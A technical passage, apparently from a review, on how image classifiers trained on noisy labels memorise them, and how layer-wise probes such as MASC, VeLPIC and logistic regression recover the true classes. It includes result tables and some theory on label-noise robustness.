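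Manifold capacity averages over random groupings of the classes, so it can't identify which classes or images the network has memorised. It also describes where the labels are easy to read, which may not be where the network stores them. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur reported in 2021 that a nearest-neighbour probe could predict the labels of mislabelled images only in the last few layers. But early layers may preserve small differences between individual images that later layers then turn into labels. The network would then need the weights of both to memorise the labels, although a probe could read them only near the end.

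Rewinding tests the weights directly by replacing one layer's weights in the finished network with those that layer had earlier in training. In the VGG-16 experiment, rewinding only the last convolutional layer brought test accuracy back to more than 90% of its earlier peak. The three fully connected layers after it kept their final weights, so they could still classify new images when they received suitable activations.

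Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, also rewound single layers but reached a different conclusion. They changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN (photographed house numbers), and trained two ResNets and a vision transformer. Rewinding the final layers had little effect on how many of the wrong labels the networks reproduced. The layers that mattered varied between architectures and were mostly the same ones that mattered for correctly labelled images.

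The two results are compatible because the groups measured different things. The first measured accuracy on new images, while Maini and colleagues counted wrong labels on training images. A network could recover much of its test accuracy and still reproduce many of the wrong labels. The noise levels also differed widely, at 50% and 10%. Rewinding doesn't show conclusively where the labels are stored, since replacing a layer may ruin the predictions simply because later layers depend on its exact output.

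In a second test, Maini and colleagues therefore froze all layers but one, reset that layer to its initial weights, and retrained it on correctly labelled images only. For most layers of a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels. The retrained layer had not trained on those images, so the other layers must have held enough information to reproduce the labels.

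If the wrong labels don't return, the test is inconclusive, because retraining may have led the layer to another solution that fits only the correctly labelled images. This seems to have happened in one layer on MNIST, where retraining at first brought back more than 70% of the wrong labels, but by the end fewer than 10% remained.

They found a clearer difference between mislabelled and correctly labelled images when they looked at individual units. For each image, they switched off the most important units one at a time until the prediction changed, counting each filter in a convolutional layer as one unit. This took an average of 5.1 units for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. In both cases, the units were spread over several layers.

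Gupta and colleagues used model stitching, which combines layers from different networks. They joined early layers from a network trained on noisy labels to later layers from one trained on correct labels, and vice versa. Across four convolutional networks and three datasets, replacing the noisy early layers with clean ones greatly reduced memorisation and improved generalisation. With noisy early layers and clean later ones, the stitched network could not memorise perfectly. Memorising therefore depends on the later layers, but noise also affects the early ones.

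Stitching measures whether two sets of layers work together. A combination can fail even when the early layers' activations contain all the information needed, because the later layers were trained on activations arranged differently. If the researcher trains a connecting layer to translate between them, that layer may perform part of the computation itself.

These studies generally agree that wrong labels become easy to read only in later layers and that, at moderate noise, early layers keep the true classes about as separable as before. The second finding doesn't require the early layers to have learned much, since with fully random labels the earliest layer did no better than its untrained version. The studies disagree about whether the later layers store the wrong labels by themselves, but results from Maini and colleagues and from Gupta and colleagues suggest they don't.

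### What the correct labels contribute

A probe trained on correct labels has information, often a lot of it, that the network never received. Li and colleagues gave their linear model 5,000 correct labels for CIFAR-10, which carry more information than all 50,000 of the network's training labels at 80% uniform noise. Each of those noisy labels carries 5.5% as much information as a correct one, so together they carry at most as much as about 2,800 correct labels.

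A probe trained on correct labels can show that a layer still separates the classes, but not that anyone could have found those classes using the corrupted labels alone. The same limit applies to the subspace probes that Ketha and Ramaswamy trained on true labels.

Two further experiments by Li and colleagues show the difference clearly. Both used DivideMix, a training method that treats images with doubtful labels as unlabelled to avoid memorising those labels. In the first experiment, they changed 80% of the labels in CIFAR-100 to the next class in the list.

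| Network | Own test accuracy, ordinary training | Own test accuracy, DivideMix | Linear model with correct labels, on the DivideMix network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer ResNet | 7.4% | 0.2% | 76.1% |
| Nine-layer convolutional network | 8.3% | 0.3% | 68.8% |
| Four-layer perceptron | 4.5% | 1.3% | 11.9% |

The most common label for every class was now the wrong one. A network that learned this pattern perfectly would be wrong on every new image, and the ResNet was wrong on nearly all of them. Its layers still separated the classes well, so the linear model only had to learn which label belonged to each group, and it learned this from the correct labels. Someone with only the corrupted labels could have found the same groups of images but, without knowing how the labels had changed, would have labelled nearly all of them wrongly.

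In the second experiment, the training labels omitted even the groups. Li and colleagues coloured one pixel pink in each CIFAR-10 photograph and defined the true label as the pixel's position. They replaced every training label with the ordinary class of the photograph, such as "cat". The perceptron and the convolutional network both predicted the position with about 10% accuracy, which is chance level. A linear model trained on correct labels scored 99.65% on the perceptron's activations and 10.15% on the convolutional network's.

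The perceptron's layer kept the pixel's position even though its training labels did not refer to it, but a linear model could not recover the position from the convolutional network's layer. If the position was unrelated to the photograph's content, a probe trained on the network's own labels could not have located the pixel better than chance in either network.

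## Probes trained on the same wrong labels as the network

A probe trained on correct labels can beat a memorising network just because its labels are better. Ketha and Ramaswamy removed that advantage by building their probes from the same training images and corrupted labels as the network. The best probe still beat the network in 31 of 32 comparisons, by 0.1 to 57 percentage points.

### Two explanations for the lost accuracy

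The experiment tested whether a memorising network's layers lose information about the true classes, or retain it while the output fails to use it. If a probe classifies new images more accurately than the network, that is evidence that at least one layer retains this information. The same probe might also fit the corrupted training labels. Ketha and Ramaswamy compare this with a puzzle in neuroscience, where a decoder reading a sample of neurons from a well-trained mouse, rat or human can be more accurate than the subject's own behaviour.

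A good probe score alone is not conclusive evidence about the hidden layers, because a classifier on the raw pixels might also beat a memorising network. Ketha and Ramaswamy therefore ran their probe on the pixels too, and it often did better on the hidden layers than on the pixels. Untrained layers are a harder comparison, since the probe also scores well above chance on them.

### The minimum angle subspace classifier

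Their main probe, the minimum angle subspace classifier (MASC), represents each class by a subspace, which is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent through the origin.

1. Record the activations of all training images at the chosen layer, and group them by training label, right or wrong.
2. Add the negative of every activation vector to its group. The average of each group is then exactly zero, so the subspace will pass through the origin.
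3. Run principal component analysis on each group, and keep the leading directions p₁ to p_k that together hold 99% of the variance. These directions span the class's subspace.
4. Project the activation vector h of a new image onto each subspace, and measure the angle between h and its projection.
5. Predict the class with the smallest angle.

For one class, the angle θ satisfies

cos² θ = [(h·p₁)² + … + (h·p_k)²] / ‖h‖²

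The denominator is the same for every class, so MASC picks the class with the largest sum of squares. In their follow-up paper, Ketha and Ramaswamy use this to prove that MASC is a quadratic classifier. Its boundaries can curve, so it is not a linear probe. Subspace classifiers are an older idea, and Yu and McKelvey's *A Unified Subspace Classification Framework Developed for Diagnostic System Using Microwave Signal* uses MASC to abbreviate a different method, the "maximum angle subspace classifier".

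For example, suppose a layer has three features, class A has the activations (3, 1, 0) and (3, −1, 0), and class B has (3, 0, 1) and (3, 0, −1). After we add the negatives, the variance along each axis is the average squared coordinate, which for class A is 9, 1 and 0. The first axis holds 90% of the variance and the second 10%, so class A's subspace is the plane of the first two axes. By the same calculation, class B's subspace is the plane of the first and third axes.

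A new activation, (3, 1, 0.5), projects to (3, 1, 0) on A's plane and (3, 0, 0.5) on B's plane. It makes an angle of about 9 degrees with the first projection and about 18 degrees with the second, so MASC predicts A.

Label noise changes the subspaces. If a fifth of the labels in each class are swapped, the variances for class A become 9, 0.8 and 0.2. The first two axes hold only 98% of the variance, so the 99% rule keeps all three. Both subspaces then fill the whole space, both angles are zero, and MASC can't distinguish the classes. Keeping 95% of the variance instead would restore the two planes and the right answer.

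Real layers have hundreds or thousands of features, so exact ties are unlikely, and a little information about the true class can have a large effect. On MNIST at 80% corruption, sevens make up 28% of the images labelled 7 but only 8% of the images with any other label. If the activations didn't depend on the wrong labels, a direction that only sevens activate would have 3.5 times as much variance among images labelled 7 as among those with any other label. It could then pass the 99% cut only for the label 7.

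The measurements partly agree with the toy example. In the perceptrons and in a convolutional network trained on pictures of clothing, the subspaces needed more directions as corruption rose, and the number needed varied less between classes. On that network and the MNIST perceptron, keeping 75%, 50% or 25% of the variance, or one direction per class, often gave better results than keeping 99%. But 99% worked best for a larger network, AlexNet, on CIFAR-100 at 20% and 40% corruption. The main results all use 99%, so a better-tuned version might recover more than they show.

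### Results on eight networks

Ketha and Ramaswamy tested eight pairs of network and dataset. They trained the four-layer perceptron on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and a small convolutional network on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. They trained AlexNet on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes, and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Training stopped when a network fitted at least 99% of its labels or after 500 epochs. Some networks reached 500 epochs before they fitted 99%. At 80% corruption, AlexNet had fitted 88% of its Tiny ImageNet labels and the convolutional network 92% of its Fashion-MNIST labels.

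The table gives accuracy on new images with true labels, averaged over three training runs. Each cell lists the network's own accuracy first, then MASC's accuracy on the best layer.

| Network and data | 20% corruption | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | 87.4 → 96.9 | 73.3 → 96.5 | 54.2 → 94.8 | 32.1 → 83.4 |
| Perceptron, CIFAR-10 | 48.6 → 53.4 | 40.4 → 50.2 | 30.6 → 44.9 | 19.7 → 32.4 |
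| Convolutional, MNIST | 87.5 → 96.1 | 69.4 → 95.2 | 47.1 → 93.6 | 28.3 → 85.2 |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | 77.7 → 83.6 | 61.4 → 81.9 | 43.3 → 80.0 | 25.6 → 73.9 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 60.5 → 61.9 | 46.2 → 49.0 | 31.0 → 39.3 | 18.3 → 29.3 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 28.4 → 38.0 | 20.5 → 31.4 | 9.6 → 15.9 | 3.4 → 5.0 |
| AlexNet, Tiny ImageNet | 9.7 → 12.4 | 5.4 → 8.4 | 2.0 → 2.9 | 0.7 → 0.8 |
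| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 67.4 → 67.1 | 51.5 → 62.0 | 34.5 → 57.7 | 20.0 → 43.9 |

The paper's main table gives the gains as percentages of the network's own accuracy, which makes some of them look larger than they are. At 80% corruption, the gain is 159.93% (51 percentage points) for the MNIST perceptron and 45% (less than 2 percentage points) for AlexNet on CIFAR-100, where the probe still misclassifies 95% of new images.

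The only failure is ResNet-18 at 20% corruption, where the best probe was 0.28 points less accurate than the network. At 100% corruption, no probe built from the corrupted labels can be expected to beat guessing.

Ketha and Ramaswamy chose the best layer by its accuracy on the same test images they used for the final score, which favours the probe. The effect is probably small. With 10,000 test images, an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so picking the highest-scoring of a few layers could add perhaps a point by chance. That hardly matters for a gain of 51 points, but it could account for the whole 0.1-point gain on Tiny ImageNet.

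The best layer to probe also differs between networks. In the MNIST perceptron at 80% corruption, the probe passed 80% accuracy on the later layers. This can be consistent with the finding in *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* that memorisation occurs mostly in the deeper layers, because a layer that makes wrong labels easier to read may still let a probe recover the true classes of new images. In ResNet-18, MASC did best on the earliest layers tested, just before and just after the first group of residual blocks, and no probe beat the network on the later layers.

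In most of the networks, MASC did best on the layers with the most features. ResNet-18's two best layers have 16,384 each.

### Networks before they memorise

Networks that have memorised their labels are a weak baseline for a probe, because most of them classified new images much better earlier in training. Ketha and Ramaswamy therefore also compared MASC with the highest test accuracy each network reached at any epoch.

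Most of the advantage disappears on this comparison. The MNIST perceptron's peak accuracy was above 90% even at 80% corruption, while the best probe on the finished network scored 83.4%. For the convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, the best probe came close to the peak. AlexNet on CIFAR-100 is an exception, since a probe on at least one layer beat the network's peak when corruption was below 60%.

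Someone who is still training a network could often do as well by stopping early as by using a probe. This doesn't weaken the case for latent generalisation, because the question was whether memorising destroys a network's ability to separate the true classes, and for several networks the probe recovered most of the lost accuracy.

The networks also had no explicit regularisation, such as dropout, which switches off random units during training. This follows earlier studies of memorisation, but it makes the networks less accurate than they could be. Even with correct labels, ResNet-18 reached only 80.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and AlexNet 36.8% on CIFAR-100.

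Tests with dropout were inconclusive. At 80% corruption, for example, the convolutional network trained on MNIST with dropout fitted only 71% of its labels and was slightly less accurate on new images than without dropout. In their follow-up, Ketha and Ramaswamy found that dropout usually made little difference to MASC's accuracy over the course of training.

### Other probes on the same labels

If only MASC had beaten the networks, its particular geometry might have been responsible. Ketha and Ramaswamy tried five other probes on every layer, all built from the same corrupted labels:

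- Logistic regression, trained for 20 epochs.
- Nearest class mean, which averages the activations for each label and picks the average at the smallest angle to the new activation.
- k-nearest neighbours, which takes a vote among the five training activations at the smallest angles.
- Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which gives each class a Gaussian distribution with its own mean and a spread shared by all classes.
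- Quadratic discriminant analysis, which also gives each class its own spread.

The probes performed similarly overall, and none was consistently best. On most layers of AlexNet on CIFAR-100 and of the MNIST perceptron, MASC did better than both nearest class mean and logistic regression at 20% and 40% corruption. In the convolutional networks, nearest class mean usually did better than MASC, and MASC usually did better than logistic regression. Nearest class mean stores only one vector per class, so recovering the true classes doesn't require a large or flexible probe.

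An earlier study had already found something similar with LDA. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Inference via Generative Classifiers for Handling Noisy Labels*, trained networks on noisy labels and then replaced the output layer with a classifier that scores class c as

μ_cᵀ Σ⁻¹ h − ½ μ_cᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ_c + log β_c

Here μ_c is the average activation for label c, Σ is the shared covariance matrix, and β_c is the share of training images with that label. The score is linear in h, so this is a linear probe, although its weights are computed from averages rather than by minimising a loss.

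Lee and colleagues noticed that mislabelled images tended to lie outside the main cluster for their label. They therefore also tried a robust version of the classifier, which looks for a tightly packed subset containing a little more than half of each label's activations and computes the averages from that subset alone. They then combined robust classifiers from several layers. They weighted the layers using 1,000 validation images whose labels were also noisy, so the method needed no labels known to be correct.

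The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 60% of the training labels changed to other classes. DenseNet and ResNet are both convolutional networks.

| Classifier | DenseNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| The network's own output | 55.4% | 40.0% |
| LDA on the last hidden layer | 60.1% | 42.8% |
| Robust LDA on the last hidden layer | 67.7% | 44.9% |
| Robust LDA on several layers | 75.5% | 54.6% |

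These networks were stronger than Ketha and Ramaswamy's, reaching about 94% accuracy when trained on correct labels. So the advantage of probes over memorising networks is not limited to weakly trained networks.

It may depend on the noise being random, however. Lee and colleagues also trained DenseNet on labels produced by weak classifiers, which tend to confuse similar classes, such as cats and dogs. With between 32% and 38% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, the robust method applied to several layers gained less than 2 points over the network, compared with 9.5 points under 40% random noise. Ketha and Ramaswamy tested only random noise, but human annotators' mistakes are also likely to follow patterns.

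### Subspaces built from true labels

Ketha and Ramaswamy then rebuilt the subspaces using the true labels of the same training images, without changing the networks. The results show how much of the remaining error came from the probe's labels and how much from the layer. The results at 80% corruption were as follows.

| Network and data | MASC with corrupted labels | MASC with true labels | Same architecture trained on true labels |
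|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | 83.4% | 95.8% | 97.9% |
| Perceptron, CIFAR-10 | 32.4% | 48.4% | 56.4% |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 85.2% | 96.1% | 99.2% |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | 73.9% | 79.9% | 90.7% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 29.3% | 43.7% | 75.0% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 5.0% | 15.0% | 36.8% |
| AlexNet, Tiny ImageNet | 0.8% | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 43.9% | 65.8% | 80.0% |

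On MNIST, training the probe on true labels brought its accuracy within about 3 points of that of a network trained only on correct labels. AlexNet's layers gave much worse results. On CIFAR-100, training on true labels tripled the probe's accuracy, but it was still less than half that of the cleanly trained network.

At low corruption, training the probe on true labels instead of the corrupted ones made little difference to its accuracy. On the MNIST perceptron with 20% corruption, true labels raised accuracy by only 0.02 points, so the wrong labels had barely harmed the subspaces. On Fashion-MNIST with 40% corruption, true labels lowered accuracy by a quarter of a point.

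Networks trained at 100% corruption were no more accurate than guessing, but MASC with true labels scored 95% on the last hidden layer of the MNIST perceptron and 69% on a layer of the Fashion-MNIST network. On AlexNet trained on CIFAR-100 it scored only 4%, compared with 1% for guessing. The MNIST result shows that a network can memorise 60,000 random labels and still have a layer from which most digits can be identified. The network may not have learned to separate the digits, though, because they are already fairly easy to tell apart from their pixels.

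### How much of the noise the probe fits

Ketha and Ramaswamy also ran the reverse experiment. They trained networks on correct labels, then corrupted the labels and built MASC from the corrupted ones. The networks had never been trained on the wrong labels, so any memorisation of them came from the probe.

At 80% corruption with ten classes, a network that predicts the true class of every example matches only 28% of the corrupted labels. The relative gains in the paper imply that MASC matched about 29% of them on the best layer of the MNIST perceptron and 42% on the best layer of the Fashion-MNIST network. It matched nearly all of them on the CIFAR-10 perceptron and both AlexNets.

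In AlexNet, this happens because each class has only 500 training images, while the largest layers have 4,096 features. The images of one class span at most 500 dimensions, so its subspace can pass very close to all of them, whatever their true classes are. This doesn't explain the result for the CIFAR-10 perceptron, where each class has 5,000 images and the hidden layers have at most 2,048 features. Each training image still helps to set the subspace for its own label, which probably brings that subspace slightly closer to the image than the other subspaces are.

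Ketha and Ramaswamy suggest that it may be harder for a probe to memorise labels using the layers of a network that does well on new images. One of their own networks doesn't fit this pattern. The MNIST perceptron they trained with a different optimiser, Adam, classified 98.3% of new digits correctly, yet MASC fitted more than 90% of a completely random set of labels on one of its layers.

Fitting the corrupted labels did not necessarily make the probe less accurate on new images. On the cleanly trained AlexNets, MASC reproduced nearly all the corrupted labels but still often matched or beat the network's accuracy on new images.

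The same thing happened in memorising networks. Ketha and Ramaswamy replaced each corrupted training label with MASC's prediction from the best layer, and counted how many labels this corrected and how many it made wrong. The probe used the corrupted labels throughout. They report these counts for seven of the eight networks. The results at 80% corruption were as follows.

| Network and data | Wrong labels corrected | Correct labels spoiled | Labels wrong before | Labels wrong after |
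|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | 7.8% | 0% | 72% | 66% |
| Perceptron, CIFAR-10 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 72% | 72% |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 72.1% | 2.5% | 72% | 21% |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | 66.2% | 9.3% | 72% | 27% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 5.5% | 4.5% | 72% | 69% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.1% | 1.4% | 79% | 79% |
| AlexNet, Tiny ImageNet | 0.4% | 47.0% | 80% | 89% |

The clearest comparison is between the two MNIST networks, a perceptron and a convolutional network. MASC was about equally accurate on new digits for both, at 83% and 85%. On the training digits, it corrected nearly three quarters of the convolutional network's wrong labels but fewer than a tenth of the perceptron's. The perceptron's probe had overfitted, in that it reproduced most of the wrong labels, but it was little or no less accurate on new digits than the convolutional network's probe. The number of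 features may explain the difference in overfitting, since the perceptron's largest layers have 2,048 features and the convolutional network's largest tested layer has 576.

### Relabelling and retraining

To repair the memorising networks, Ketha and Ramaswamy used a fifth of the test images to choose the best layer, relabelled the training set with MASC's predictions from that layer, and trained each network further on the new labels. They trained for up to 30 epochs, stopping early if accuracy on the same fifth had not improved for three epochs. They scored the result on the other four fifths, so they did not choose the layer using the images that determined the final score.

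The relabelling table may explain the mixed results. A probe that reproduces the labels it was given gives the network almost no new information, however well it classifies new images. This happened with the CIFAR-10 perceptron and with AlexNet on CIFAR-100. On Tiny ImageNet, relabelling made the labels worse. At 20% corruption, it nearly doubled the number of wrong labels because MASC changed almost a quarter of the correct ones.

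At 80% corruption, the method produced much cleaner labels only for the convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Even in these cases, it did not rely on corrupted labels alone, because Ketha and Ramaswamy used correctly labelled images to choose the layer and to decide when to stop training.

Repeating the relabelling with subspaces built from true labels removed more than 99% of the wrong labels for both perceptrons, which is unsurprising because the probe was built using the correct labels for the same images. On Tiny ImageNet at 80% corruption, it still left more labels wrong than before.

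## How the fitting rule decides whether a probe overfits

A logistic regression probe and a nearest-class-mean probe can draw the same boundaries. Each computes one weighted sum of the activations per class, and on the last hidden layer of the MNIST perceptron each has about 20,000 weights. The nearest-class-mean probe calculates its weights from averages of the activations, while logistic regression adjusts its weights to reduce the loss on the training labels. When the labels are corrupted, the two rules can lead to very different accuracy on new images.

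### Why averages resist label noise

Suppose there are ten equally common classes and the corruption degree is p. Consider all the images that end up with label c. A share 1 − p of them skipped the random draw and belong to class c. The rest received the label from the draw and are a random mixture of all ten classes. Write m_c for the average activation vector of class c, and m for the average over all images. The expected average for label c is then

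m′_c = (1 − p) m_c + p m

At 80% corruption, this is 0.2 times the true class average plus 0.8 times the overall average. The overall average is the same for every label, so it cancels when we subtract one label's average from another's:

m′_a − m′_b = 0.2 (m_a − m_b)

The differences between classes shrink to a fifth of their true size but keep their direction. For example, suppose a unit's average activation is 5 for sevens, 1 for ones and 2 for all digits together. With the corrupted labels, the averages become 2.6 for images labelled 7 and 1.8 for images labelled 1. The gap shrinks from 4 to 0.8, but the average for images labelled 7 is still higher.

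A probe that picks the class with the nearest average draws the boundary between two classes at right angles to the line joining their averages, so label noise does not tilt the boundary. Label noise can shift the boundary sideways unless both class averages are equally far from the overall average.

The formula gives expected values, but real averages also vary by chance. This variation doesn't shrink along with the differences, so at 80% corruption, as with corrupted validation labels, the same relative precision takes about 25 times as many images. MNIST's roughly 6,000 training images per digit are then equivalent to about 240 correctly labelled ones, and the 500 per class in CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet to about 20. This may be partly why probes recovered most of the digits at 80% corruption but very few of AlexNet's classes.

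The two-class version of this result comes from van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*. If each label flips with probability ρ, the noise multiplies the weights of the class-average classifier by 1 − 2ρ. As long as ρ is below one half, that factor is positive and every prediction stays the same. The same holds for least squares, whose weights are

w = (average of hhᵀ)⁻¹ × (average of yh)

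where y is 1 for one class and −1 for the other. The first factor doesn't involve the labels, so noise can only rescale the second.

With two classes, least squares gives the same direction as LDA, which Lee and colleagues used in place of a network's output layer. On a 34-layer ResNet trained on noisy CIFAR-10 labels, they found that LDA was more accurate than both plain class averages and the network's own output. Unlike plain averages, LDA corrects for some features varying much more than others.

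All these results hold only when the label noise is uniform. When the noise changes most labels to the next class in the list, as in Li and colleagues' experiment, averaging more images only makes the error more consistent.

### When the activations depend on the wrong labels

The derivation, like the theory of the noise bed, assumes that an image's activations don't depend on its assigned label. That assumption fails for the training images in the late layers of a memorising network.

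We can add this effect to the formula. Let m_c and m now be averages over new images, which the network has never had to memorise, and let δ_c be the average shift that memorising gives to training images with label c. Then

m′_c = (1 − p) m_c + p m + δ_c

The shifts do little harm in directions that new images hardly activate, but in directions that distinguish the true classes they can outweigh the useful differences, which the noise has already shrunk. In a layer with full neural collapse, the network maps all training images with one label to a single point, so the average for that label is that point.

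As label noise increased, Lee and colleagues' robust version of LDA lost accuracy sharply on the last hidden layer of the 34-layer ResNet but lost less on earlier blocks. They suggest this is because early layers change little when the labels are noisy and because their estimator works better with fewer features. But mislabelled images still tended to lie outside the main cluster for their label, so they had not fully collapsed into it, at least at moderate noise.

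### What minimising the loss does

Logistic regression starts out much like a class-average probe. For class c, let yᵢ be 1 if training image i has the label c and 0 otherwise, and let qᵢ be the probability that the probe gives to class c. Each step of gradient descent changes the weights for class c by a small multiple of

(1/n) × [(y₁ − q₁)h₁ + … + (yₙ − qₙ)hₙ]

If all the weights start at zero, every qᵢ is 1/10. If the labels are also equally common, the expression equals one tenth of the difference between the average for label c and the average over all training images. After one step, the probe therefore ranks the classes by their averages, and noise cancels in the same way.

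In later steps, as the probe learns the true classes, yᵢ − qᵢ approaches zero for the correctly labelled images, so they have little further effect on the weights. For an image of a 7 labelled 3, the probe gives 3 a low probability, so yᵢ − qᵢ stays close to 1. The wrong labels come to dominate the updates, and the probe starts to fit them one by one if it has enough features.

Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) proved in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* that a linear classifier can go through both stages. Their examples come from two Gaussian clouds of points in d dimensions, with centres two units apart. In high dimensions, a typical point lies much further from its own centre than the centres lie from each other, and the points vary in many directions unrelated to the true classes. With probability p, each label is replaced by a random draw from the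 two classes. The classifier minimises cross-entropy by gradient descent.

The theorem applies when the clouds' spread in each direction is small enough, d and the number of examples n are both very large, and d/n lies between 1 − p/2 and 1. The classifier's accuracy on the mislabelled examples, scored against their true classes, starts near 50% and rises above 99.99%. If training continues long enough, the classifier fits every wrong label by using directions perpendicular to the line between the two centres, and this accuracy falls to zero.

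Liu and colleagues use Cover's count of separable labellings to prove that the classifier can fit all the labels. Their proof requires a lower limit on d/n, but memorising may not begin at that limit, since by Cover's count a linear classifier can fit most purely random labellings once d exceeds n/2.

None of Ketha and Ramaswamy's networks meets the conditions. At the last hidden layer of the MNIST perceptron, d/n is only 0.03. A probe can still memorise the wrong labels there, but only because the network has already made them linearly separable.

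Minimising the loss can also fail when a probe has far too few features to memorise anything. Van Rooyen and colleagues cite a 2010 theorem by Long and Servedio about a family of losses that includes the logistic loss. For any rate of random label flips above zero, there is a linearly separable dataset on which a linear classifier that minimises such a loss does no better than guessing.

In one version of the example, all the data lie at three points in a plane. Van Rooyen and colleagues trained classifiers on 800 examples from these points and repeated the experiment 125 times. With 40% of the labels flipped, a classifier trained with the hinge loss, the loss of a support vector machine, misclassified 42% of new examples on average, while the class-average classifier misclassified none. The example is contrived and works only if the classifier has no bias term, but it shows that a linear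 classifier can fail to recover the true classes without fitting individual wrong labels.

A penalty on large weights makes logistic regression more like the class-average classifier. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that as the penalty grows, the direction of the weights that minimise the loss approaches that of the class-average classifier's weights. The penalty keeps the scores close to zero, where the loss is almost linear, and minimising a linear loss with this penalty gives the class-average classifier. Stopping after a few steps of gradient descent has a similar effect. Whether logistic regression overfits therefore depends on its penalty and training time as well as on the layer.

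### From subspaces to single directions

MASC, the subspace probe, also builds its rule from groups of activations instead of minimising a loss. In their second paper, from March 2026, Ketha and Ramaswamy asked whether it succeeds because its boundaries can curve. They first proved that it is a quadratic classifier. MASC picks the class whose subspace makes the smallest angle with the activation vector h, which is the class with the largest sum of squares, (h·p₁)² + … + (h·p_k)². This sum is quadratic because expanding it gives only products of two activations.

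In the earlier example with three features, class A has the activations (3, 1, 0) and (3, −1, 0), and class B has (3, 0, 1) and (3, 0, −1). MASC classifies all four points correctly by comparing the square of the second feature with the square of the third. No linear probe can do this, because both pairs have the midpoint (3, 0, 0), which would have to lie on both sides of the separating hyperplane.

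To test how much of the hidden accuracy a linear rule could recover, Ketha and Ramaswamy built a probe that keeps only one direction per class. They call it the Vector Linear Probe Intermediate-layer Classifier, or VeLPIC. For each label, it works as follows:

1. Collect the activations of all training images with that label, and add the negative of each one, as MASC does.
2. Find the leading principal direction, a vector of length 1.
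3. Average the projections of the original activations onto this direction. If the average is negative, reverse the direction.

VeLPIC then predicts the class whose direction has the largest dot product with the new activation vector. The third step is necessary because a principal direction and its opposite describe the same line. MASC doesn't need it, since squaring removes the sign.

The leading direction is often close to the class average. Principal component analysis here uses the average of hhᵀ, which equals the class average times its own transpose, plus the covariance. Activations that pass through max(0, x) are never negative, so their averages can be large compared with their spread. Label noise also mixes these matrices in the same proportions as the averages, 0.2 and 0.8 at 80% corruption. But a leading direction doesn't change in exact proportion to its matrix, so the fivefold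 shrinkage is only approximate for VeLPIC, and the approximation is good only when the classes differ slightly.

MASC's subspaces come from the same mixed matrices, but because they retain 99% of the variance, they include low-variance directions that depend on a few individual images. MASC can therefore fit wrong labels in a way that VeLPIC cannot.

One measurement suggests that VeLPIC fits little of the noise, even on the last hidden layer. Ketha and Ramaswamy copied its directions into the output layers of several networks and measured accuracy on the corrupted training labels. Except at 100% corruption, accuracy tended to level off near the share of labels that were still correct, which is 28% at 80% corruption with ten classes. If all the images with the same label had collapsed to a single point, VeLPIC would have matched nearly all the labels. The wrong labels must therefore depend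 mostly on weaker directions, which the network's output layer can use but VeLPIC ignores.

### Accuracy over the course of training

Ketha and Ramaswamy tracked the probes through training on seven of their eight pairs of network and dataset, leaving out AlexNet on CIFAR-100. They saved each network before training, at every second epoch up to the 20th, and then every five epochs, or every ten for AlexNet. At each point, they refitted MASC, VeLPIC and logistic regression to every tested layer using the corrupted labels.

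At corruption degrees from 20% to 80%, MASC's accuracy in most networks rose with the network's until the network's early peak. On its best layers, MASC's accuracy then usually fell less steeply than the network's and levelled off higher. VeLPIC's accuracy also levelled off above the network's in most cases, and on many layers it ended well above MASC's, especially at high corruption.

Logistic regression did worse than MASC and VeLPIC. In most cases, its accuracy on at least one or two layers largely followed the network's, including the fall after the peak. On many other layers, it levelled off below theirs instead of falling, as in the convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at high corruption.

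The ranking of the probes also varied between layers and architectures.

| Network and data | MASC and logistic regression | MASC and VeLPIC |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptrons, MNIST and CIFAR-10 | Logistic regression better on early layers, MASC on later ones | MASC better on some later layers |
| Convolutional, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | MASC better on early layers, logistic regression on later ones | MASC better on some early layers |
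| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Logistic regression better on early layers, MASC on later ones | VeLPIC better on the layer with the most features |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | MASC better on early layers, logistic regression on later ones | MASC much better on the two earliest layers, VeLPIC on later ones under heavy noise, late in training |

ResNet-18 is the main exception. During training, MASC's accuracy hardly changed on the network's earliest tested layer and rose only slightly on the next. At high corruption, MASC's accuracy on both layers stayed well above the network's own throughout training. VeLPIC was much less accurate than MASC on these layers, so one direction per class was not enough there. The classes may need a curved boundary, as in the example with three features, or a better linear probe may exist.

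Logistic regression did even worse than VeLPIC on those two layers at high corruption. Each layer has 16,384 features for 50,000 training images, a ratio of 0.33, which is above Candès and Sur's threshold of about 0.26 for separating a randomly chosen tenth of the images from the rest. If the features were well spread, logistic regression could fit any labels on these layers, even if the network had done nothing to separate the classes. Neighbouring positions in a convolutional layer tend to have similar activations, so the probe's real capacity is probably lower.

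In *How Does Perfect Fitting Affect Representation Learning?*, Sharon and Dar (2024) also found that a standard probe on ResNet-18 can follow the rise and fall in the network's test error, but only near the output. They trained the network for 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. Its test error fell, rose as the network began to fit all its labels, and then fell again, a pattern known as epoch-wise double descent. At many points during training, they fitted linear probes by minimising cross-entropy, and only the probe on the fourth and deepest block clearly showed the same pattern.

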